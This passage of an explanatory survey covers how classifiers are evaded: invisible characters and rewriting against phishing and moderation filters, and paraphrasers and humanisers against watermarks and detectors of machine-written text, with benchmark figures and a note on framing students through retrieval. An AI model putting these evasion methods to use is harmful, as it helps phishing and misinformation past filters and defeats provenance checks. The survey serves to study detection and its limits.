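Nobody publishes experiments that post altered misinformation on a live platform and count how much stays up, because this would break the platform's terms and, in most countries, the law, and every post that got through would spread more misinformation. Independent figures for complete systems are therefore scarce, and the platforms, which could measure such rates safely, publish hardly anything about their filters.

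### From a fooled model to a delivered message

Suppose 1,000 phishing emails arrive at a service whose text classifier catches 900 of them. Other layers, such as sender and link checks, catch 95% of whatever the classifier misses, so they stop 95 of the remaining 100 emails and 5 reach their recipients. If the attacker alters the text with an attack success rate of 80%, the classifier also misses 720 of the 900 emails it caught before, or 820 in all. The other layers stop 779 of these, and 41 are delivered.

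An 80% success rate against the model has become a 4% delivery rate. The system still stops 96% of the attack emails, but the attacker gets eight times as many through as before. For someone who sends millions, that is well worth adding a few invisible characters. Laboratory tests provide only one of the numbers needed to calculate these results, the success rate against the model.

The example assumes that the other layers work as well on altered emails as on ordinary ones, but attackers try to evade several layers at once. The loan scammers combined invisible characters with a reputable marketing platform, and the senders in Barracuda's report used hacked legitimate websites or lookalike domains with valid authentication. If such measures reduced the other layers' catch rate from 95% to 80%, 164 of the 820 emails would be delivered instead of 41.

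Email filters can check a phishing message's sender and usually a link, as well as its text. Moderation services have fewer such checks, because an insult needs no link and may come from an account that is years old. They therefore depend more on the text classifier, and its errors probably result in published posts more often than a spam classifier's errors result in delivered mail.

Human review makes up for some of this, but it takes time. The posts collected by Jian and colleagues stayed online until users reported them, and some people had read them by then. Przybyła and colleagues suggest using classifiers to choose which posts moderators review first, rather than to make the final decision. An altered text then moves down the queue instead of passing unchecked, although moderators on a busy platform may never reach the bottom.

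Retraining helps only if the defender is quicker than the attacker. The loan scammers used invisible characters for about three months, though a filter that normalised its text could have made the characters useless on the first day. Retraining takes longer because the platform must first collect and label examples of the new disguise, and Jian and colleagues found that the attacker made most of its progress within a few rounds of rewriting.

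## Detectors of machine-written text and paraphrase

A detector of machine-written text tries to identify how a text was produced. Because a student and a language model could write the same sentence about a treaty, the detector relies on statistical traces, such as a preference for probable words. A paraphrase replaces the words that carry these traces and can leave every claim unchanged. Spam, by contrast, must keep its offer and abuse its insult however they are reworded, so part of what those classifiers look for remains.

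A competent reader can judge whether an altered film review is still positive, but label preservation has to be tested differently for detectors of machine-written text. Researchers have to assign the label based on how the text was produced, because no reader can tell from a paraphrase alone whether a person or a machine wrote the original.

### Which label a rewritten text should carry

"Machine-written" can refer to the content or to the wording. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, separate the two with matched versions of 1,800 human texts. The table shows how many machine-worded versions each of two detectors caught when set to flag 1% of the human originals. Both detectors use patterns in the probabilities that language models assign to the words.

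| Version | Content from | Wording from | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | Machine | Machine | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| Written by a model, then rewritten by the same model | Machine | Machine | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Written by a person, then rewritten by a model | Person | Machine | 30.8% | 15.1% |

Machine text that a machine has paraphrased should keep the label "machine-written", since no person contributed to it, and the benchmarks agree.

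Machine text that a person has reworked is harder to label, because the label depends on how much the person changed. Perrone and Romano describe work by Dycke and colleagues that explicitly sets the cutoff for machine-written text as a minimum share of machine-written tokens. Many data sets leave the cutoff unstated and in effect count text with any machine involvement as machine-written. Under a 50% cutoff, a machine-written essay would count as human-written once a student had replaced 60% of its words. That would be the wrong label for a course that marks reasoning if the whole argument still came from the model.

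Studies disagree on how to label human text that a machine has polished. ARB counts a miss when a detector classifies such text as human-written. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), who work for the detector company Pangram, label it "human" when they train their detector. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model improve the prose of 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and Pangram flagged 64.4% of the results. That is a false positive rate of 64.4% if the right label is "human", or a false negative rate of 35.6% if it is "machine-written".

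For human text edited by a machine, "human" is the better label if the question is whose ideas the text contains, and "machine-written" is better if the rules forbid any machine wording. A third label for such text would be more accurate than either. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero offer a "mixed" verdict, but most benchmarks have only two labels.

### Four kinds of detector and the attacks of 2023

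A trained classifier learns from examples of human and machine text, while a probability-based detector needs no such examples. DetectGPT, for instance, makes small changes to a text and checks whether a language model assigns the changed versions a lower probability, as it usually does for machine text. The other two kinds of detector rely on the company that runs the language model to either watermark the model's output or store it for later comparison.

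Krishna, Song and colleagues tested all four in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They built a paraphraser called DIPPER by training a model on different English translations of the same foreign novels. It rewrites whole paragraphs, and the user can set how much it changes the vocabulary and the order of the content. The table shows the share of machine-written answers that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 1%, before and after one paraphrase at the strongest setting.

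| Detector | GPT-2, original | GPT-2, paraphrased | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trained classifier | 59.2% | 32.7% | 40.5% | 38.1% |
| DetectGPT | 74.9% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Watermark | 100% | 55.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Retrieval of stored outputs | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 96.2% |

Paraphrasing made DetectGPT miss almost all of GPT-2's answers, but it had detected hardly any of GPT-3.5's even before they were paraphrased. OpenAI withdrew its classifier for AI-written text in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

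The watermark in this test divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at every step, using a secret rule that depends on the previous token, and makes the model favour green ones. If half of all tokens would be green by chance, an ordinary 300-token text contains about 150 green tokens, and a threshold of about 170 gives a false positive rate of 1%. A watermarked text with 240 green tokens is far above that threshold. If a paraphrase keeps 30% of the pairs of neighbouring tokens, and half of the remaining tokens are green by chance, the count falls to 0.3 × 240 + 0.7 × 150 = 177, which is still above the threshold. A second paraphrase of the same strength lowers it to about 158, and the detector misses the text.

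Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, paraphrased watermarked texts repeatedly. After up to five rounds, detection at a 1% false positive rate had fallen from 99.3% to 9.7%. Raters gave 70% of the DIPPER paraphrases 4 or 5 points out of 5 for preserving the content, so the attack damaged a fair number of texts. Masrour and colleagues tested SynthID, a newer watermark from Google, by paraphrasing 200-token texts once with DIPPER. Detection at the same false positive rate fell from 66.5% to 1.5%, barely more than the 1% of unmarked texts that the detector flags by mistake.

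Trained classifiers were more robust to paraphrase in the tests by Sadasivan and colleagues. One paraphrase lowered the detection rate of OpenAI's older classifier from 100% to about 92%, and choosing the best of ten lowered it to 80%. But the text came from GPT-2, the model this classifier was built to detect.

### Searching for stored outputs

Retrieval still works on paraphrased text because it compares content. The provider stores everything its model generates, finds the stored text most similar to the one in question, and flags that text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. With 15 million stored texts, Krishna and colleagues caught 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia-style passages. With one million stored texts, they caught 90.0% of the Wikipedia-style paraphrases. A larger store contains more accidental matches, so the provider has to raise the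 threshold to keep the false positive rate at 1%.

Short texts match too many others, and the method caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 tokens. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, five rounds of paraphrasing reduced its accuracy to below about 60%. The method also raises privacy concerns and can't cover models that people run on their own computers.

Retrieval can also incriminate an innocent writer. A teacher who wanted to accuse a student could ask the language model to paraphrase the student's essay. The provider would store the paraphrase, and a later search would match the essay to it. Sadasivan and colleagues found that this worked every time.

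### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also derived a limit for detectors that judge a text by its wording. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that human and machine writing give to any one set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are such a set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. It follows that

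AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68. Catching 90% of machine text at a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as language models improve, and an attacker can reduce it by paraphrasing machine text.

Krishna and colleagues reply that the limit doesn't apply to retrieval, which depends on a record of what the model wrote. Length also matters. The total variation distance between human and machine text is at least as large for long texts as for their opening sentences, because additional text can only add evidence.

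The expected decline has also not yet made ordinary machine text hard to detect. In a 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, three commercial detectors missed at most 0.7% of texts written from a simple prompt, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms on 495 human passages. Such results require TV to be close to 1 for these texts. Detection became worse when the models imitated a particular author's style, which is the approach an attacker should take according to the theory.

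### PADBen and repeated paraphrasing

In *PADBen*, Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) set out to explain why repeated paraphrasing fools detectors even though a machine writes every version. Their benchmark contains original human text, machine-written text, human text paraphrased by people, human text paraphrased by machines, and machine text paraphrased by a machine once or three times.

Zha and colleagues paraphrased human texts ten times and measured the cosine distance between embeddings, which is one minus the cosine similarity. The distance from the human originals rose from 0.085 after two rounds to 0.134 after ten, contrary to their expectation that each round would make a text more like human writing. The distance from machine-written text stayed at about 0.70. They conclude that the meaning drifts while the machine's patterns of phrasing remain, and that texts of either origin end up in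 an "intermediate laundering region".

The evidence for such a region is weak. Each group had only 100 texts, and a constant distance from machine text doesn't show that the paraphrases moved towards it. In a separate comparison, human and machine text were only 0.195 apart. The much larger distance of 0.70 in the second experiment suggests that it compared texts on different subjects, in which case paraphrasing would hardly affect the distance. The claim that phrasing habits remain rests partly on the finding that texts moved less in a language model's internal vectors than in the embeddings, but distances in the two spaces aren't directly comparable.

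RADAR, a classifier trained in competition with a paraphraser, was the best of the 11 detectors on most tasks. The table gives its AUC with two sentences to compare and with only one.

| What RADAR had to tell apart | Two sentences | One sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Human original from machine text | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Human original from machine text paraphrased three times | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Human paraphrase of human text from machine paraphrase of human text | 0.73 | 0.65 |
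| Machine paraphrase of human text from machine paraphrase of machine text | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Machine text paraphrased once from machine text paraphrased three times | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Three rounds of paraphrasing made machine text no harder for the detector RADAR to recognise. RADAR was much worse at distinguishing human text from machine text when a machine had rewritten both. Zha and colleagues conclude that detectors can handle paraphrased machine text but not paraphrased human text.

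The first half of that conclusion depends on one detector, RADAR, and on a generous measure. On machine text paraphrased three times, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.61 when given two sentences, and Binoculars had 0.46, which is worse than guessing. RADAR detected only 14% of these texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 6% when given a single sentence. A single sentence gives any detector little evidence, so detectors might do better on longer texts.

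### Training on paraphrases

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, reported a negative result from adding paraphrases to a detector's training data, an obvious remedy when paraphrases fool it. They used a small language model to paraphrase some of their training texts and kept paraphrases with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to the original. Thresholds below 0.80 let through paraphrases that changed the meaning, while those above 0.90 left near-copies.

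They also added a contrastive loss, which rewards the detector for giving a text and its paraphrase similar vectors, and for keeping human and machine text apart. With one paraphrase and one text of the opposite label, it has the form

−log [e^(s⁺/0.07) / (e^(s⁺/0.07) + e^(s⁻/0.07))],

where s⁺ is the text's similarity to its paraphrase and s⁻ its similarity to the other text. If these are 0.6 and 0.5, the loss is 0.21. Raising the first to 0.9 reduces it to 0.003. Mady and colleagues multiplied this loss by a weight λ and added it to the ordinary classification loss.

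The table shows results on three benchmarks. HC3-SI contains machine translations, summaries and paraphrases that keep the content of their sources, MAGE contains text from many models and subjects, and RAID includes deliberate attacks. The first two columns give balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on human and machine text. The third gives the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate.

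| Training | HC3-SI | MAGE | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without either addition | 84.04% | 93.15% | 97.65% |
| Contrastive loss, λ = 0.05 | 85.45% | 90.10% | not tested |
| Contrastive loss, λ = 0.1 | 85.01% | 92.59% | 97.18% |
| Paraphrases | 84.51% | 90.35% | not tested |
| Both | 84.35% | 89.30% | 95.88% |

The gains on HC3-SI are at most 1.4 percentage points, and repeated training runs of the baseline differed by almost that much on another test. The drops of about three points on MAGE are harder to attribute to such variation. Mady and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss trains the detector to ignore the small differences of style that distinguish machine text.

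Masrour and colleagues had more success with similar training. They used humanisers, which are commercial programs that rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human. They ran both human and machine texts through these programs and labelled the results by origin, so that a humaniser's style wasn't evidence for either label. They report that the detector also recognised texts from humanisers it had not trained on. The difference in results may come from the rewriting programs, since Mady and colleagues rewrote their texts with a small general-purpose model.

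Mady and colleagues left both additions out of their final detector. On RAID, at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 97.0% of unaltered machine text and 89.6% of paraphrased text, its lowest rate for any attack. It caught as many texts with invisible characters as unaltered ones, because it removed the characters first. RAID's paraphrases come from a single pass of DIPPER, so the 89.6% is little evidence of how well the detector would catch text from current humanisers.

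### Commercial detectors against humanisers

Tests of commercial detectors agree about unaltered text and disagree widely about humanised text.

| Test | Detector | Humanised machine text caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masrour and colleagues (January 2025) | GPTZero | 60.0% | set to 5% |
| *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (January 2025) | Pangram | 97% | company's own threshold |
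| | GPTZero | 46% | company's own threshold |
| Karr and colleagues (August 2026), older abstracts | Pangram | 1.5% | 0 of 306 texts |
| | GPTZero | 4.0% | 0 of 306 texts |

In the first test, GPTZero caught 99.7% of the machine text before it was humanised. The second study, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), is independent, but its figures here come from Pangram, which cites them in its advertising. Jabarian and Imas also tested the detectors independently in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). The Decoder reports that humanisers fooled GPTZero and Originality.ai, a third commercial detector, in that study, and Pangram says that its own detector was the only one to stay accurate.

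Karr and colleagues got very different results. Pangram caught 97% of abstracts that a model had written from scratch, but hardly any machine-worded abstracts that had been humanised. The difference may be partly because humanisers improved in the 19 months between the tests, and partly because research abstracts are short. Karr and colleagues used only one humaniser, Undetectable AI, and didn't check whether its output still made scientific sense.

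Another test makes their result look less general. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, analysed the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard that runs 11 humanisers on essays, news articles and business texts. On average, seven commercial detectors gave Undetectable AI's output a 13% probability of being human, the lowest of the 11. The highest average was 96%. Undetectable AI can thus fail on one collection of texts and succeed almost every time on another, when the settings and detectors also differ. An institution can therefore learn very little about its own essays from a single percentage for "humanised text".

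Wang and colleagues also found that the humanisers often changed the content, which a paraphrase need not do. Every humaniser changed or dropped a number, a name or a quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained one. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wordings, but ten of the 11 humanisers altered a number or name in at least 20% of the documents with such details. The humanisers that changed more were not reliably better at evading detection.

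To test open detectors, Wang and colleagues started with press releases and speeches from US agencies. A language model reworded them in a stereotypical machine style, and an open humaniser then rewrote the output. At a false positive rate of 5%, Fast-DetectGPT caught 20% of the humanised texts, Binoculars caught 8%, and RADAR caught 5%, which is no better than chance. Jev, the commercial model that answers questions about a text, caught 57%, but at its ordinary threshold it classified 24% of the human originals as machine-written.

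### What a false alarm means for a student

A wrongly accused student can't disprove the charge with the essay itself, because nothing in it shows who wrote it. If a student submits 40 honest essays over a degree, and a detector has an independent 1% chance of flagging each one, the chance of at least one accusation is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. At a rate of 0.5%, it is 18%.

Humanisers make each accusation less trustworthy, because the detector catches fewer cheats but wrongly flags as many honest students as before. If a tenth of essays are machine-written and the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, about 4% of flagged students are innocent when it catches 97% of the machine-written essays. That share rises to more than half when it catches only 4% of them.

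Jabarian and Imas therefore propose that an institution first decide what false positive rate it will tolerate, then compare detectors at that rate. Only Pangram met a limit of 0.5% in their test without losing accuracy. For human text that no machine has altered, independent tests broadly support the companies' claims of rates below 1%, but most of these tests are too small to confirm a much lower rate. A detector with a true rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 495 independent passages.

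The false positive rate also depends on which verdicts the institution acts on. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. The rate was very low for the verdict "AI", but about ten times as high when "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts also counted.

The companies' figures are least useful for students who write their own essays and have a machine improve the English. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts after Gemini had reworded them, and GPTZero flagged 38%. Gemini did more than correct the grammar, so lighter help might cause fewer flags. The same detectors caught at most 4% of the machine-worded abstracts after these had been humanised, so a student who is open about using a machine can face a greater risk than one who hides it. Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions look at drafts, revision histories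 and the student's explanation, and never treat a detector's score as sufficient evidence of misconduct.
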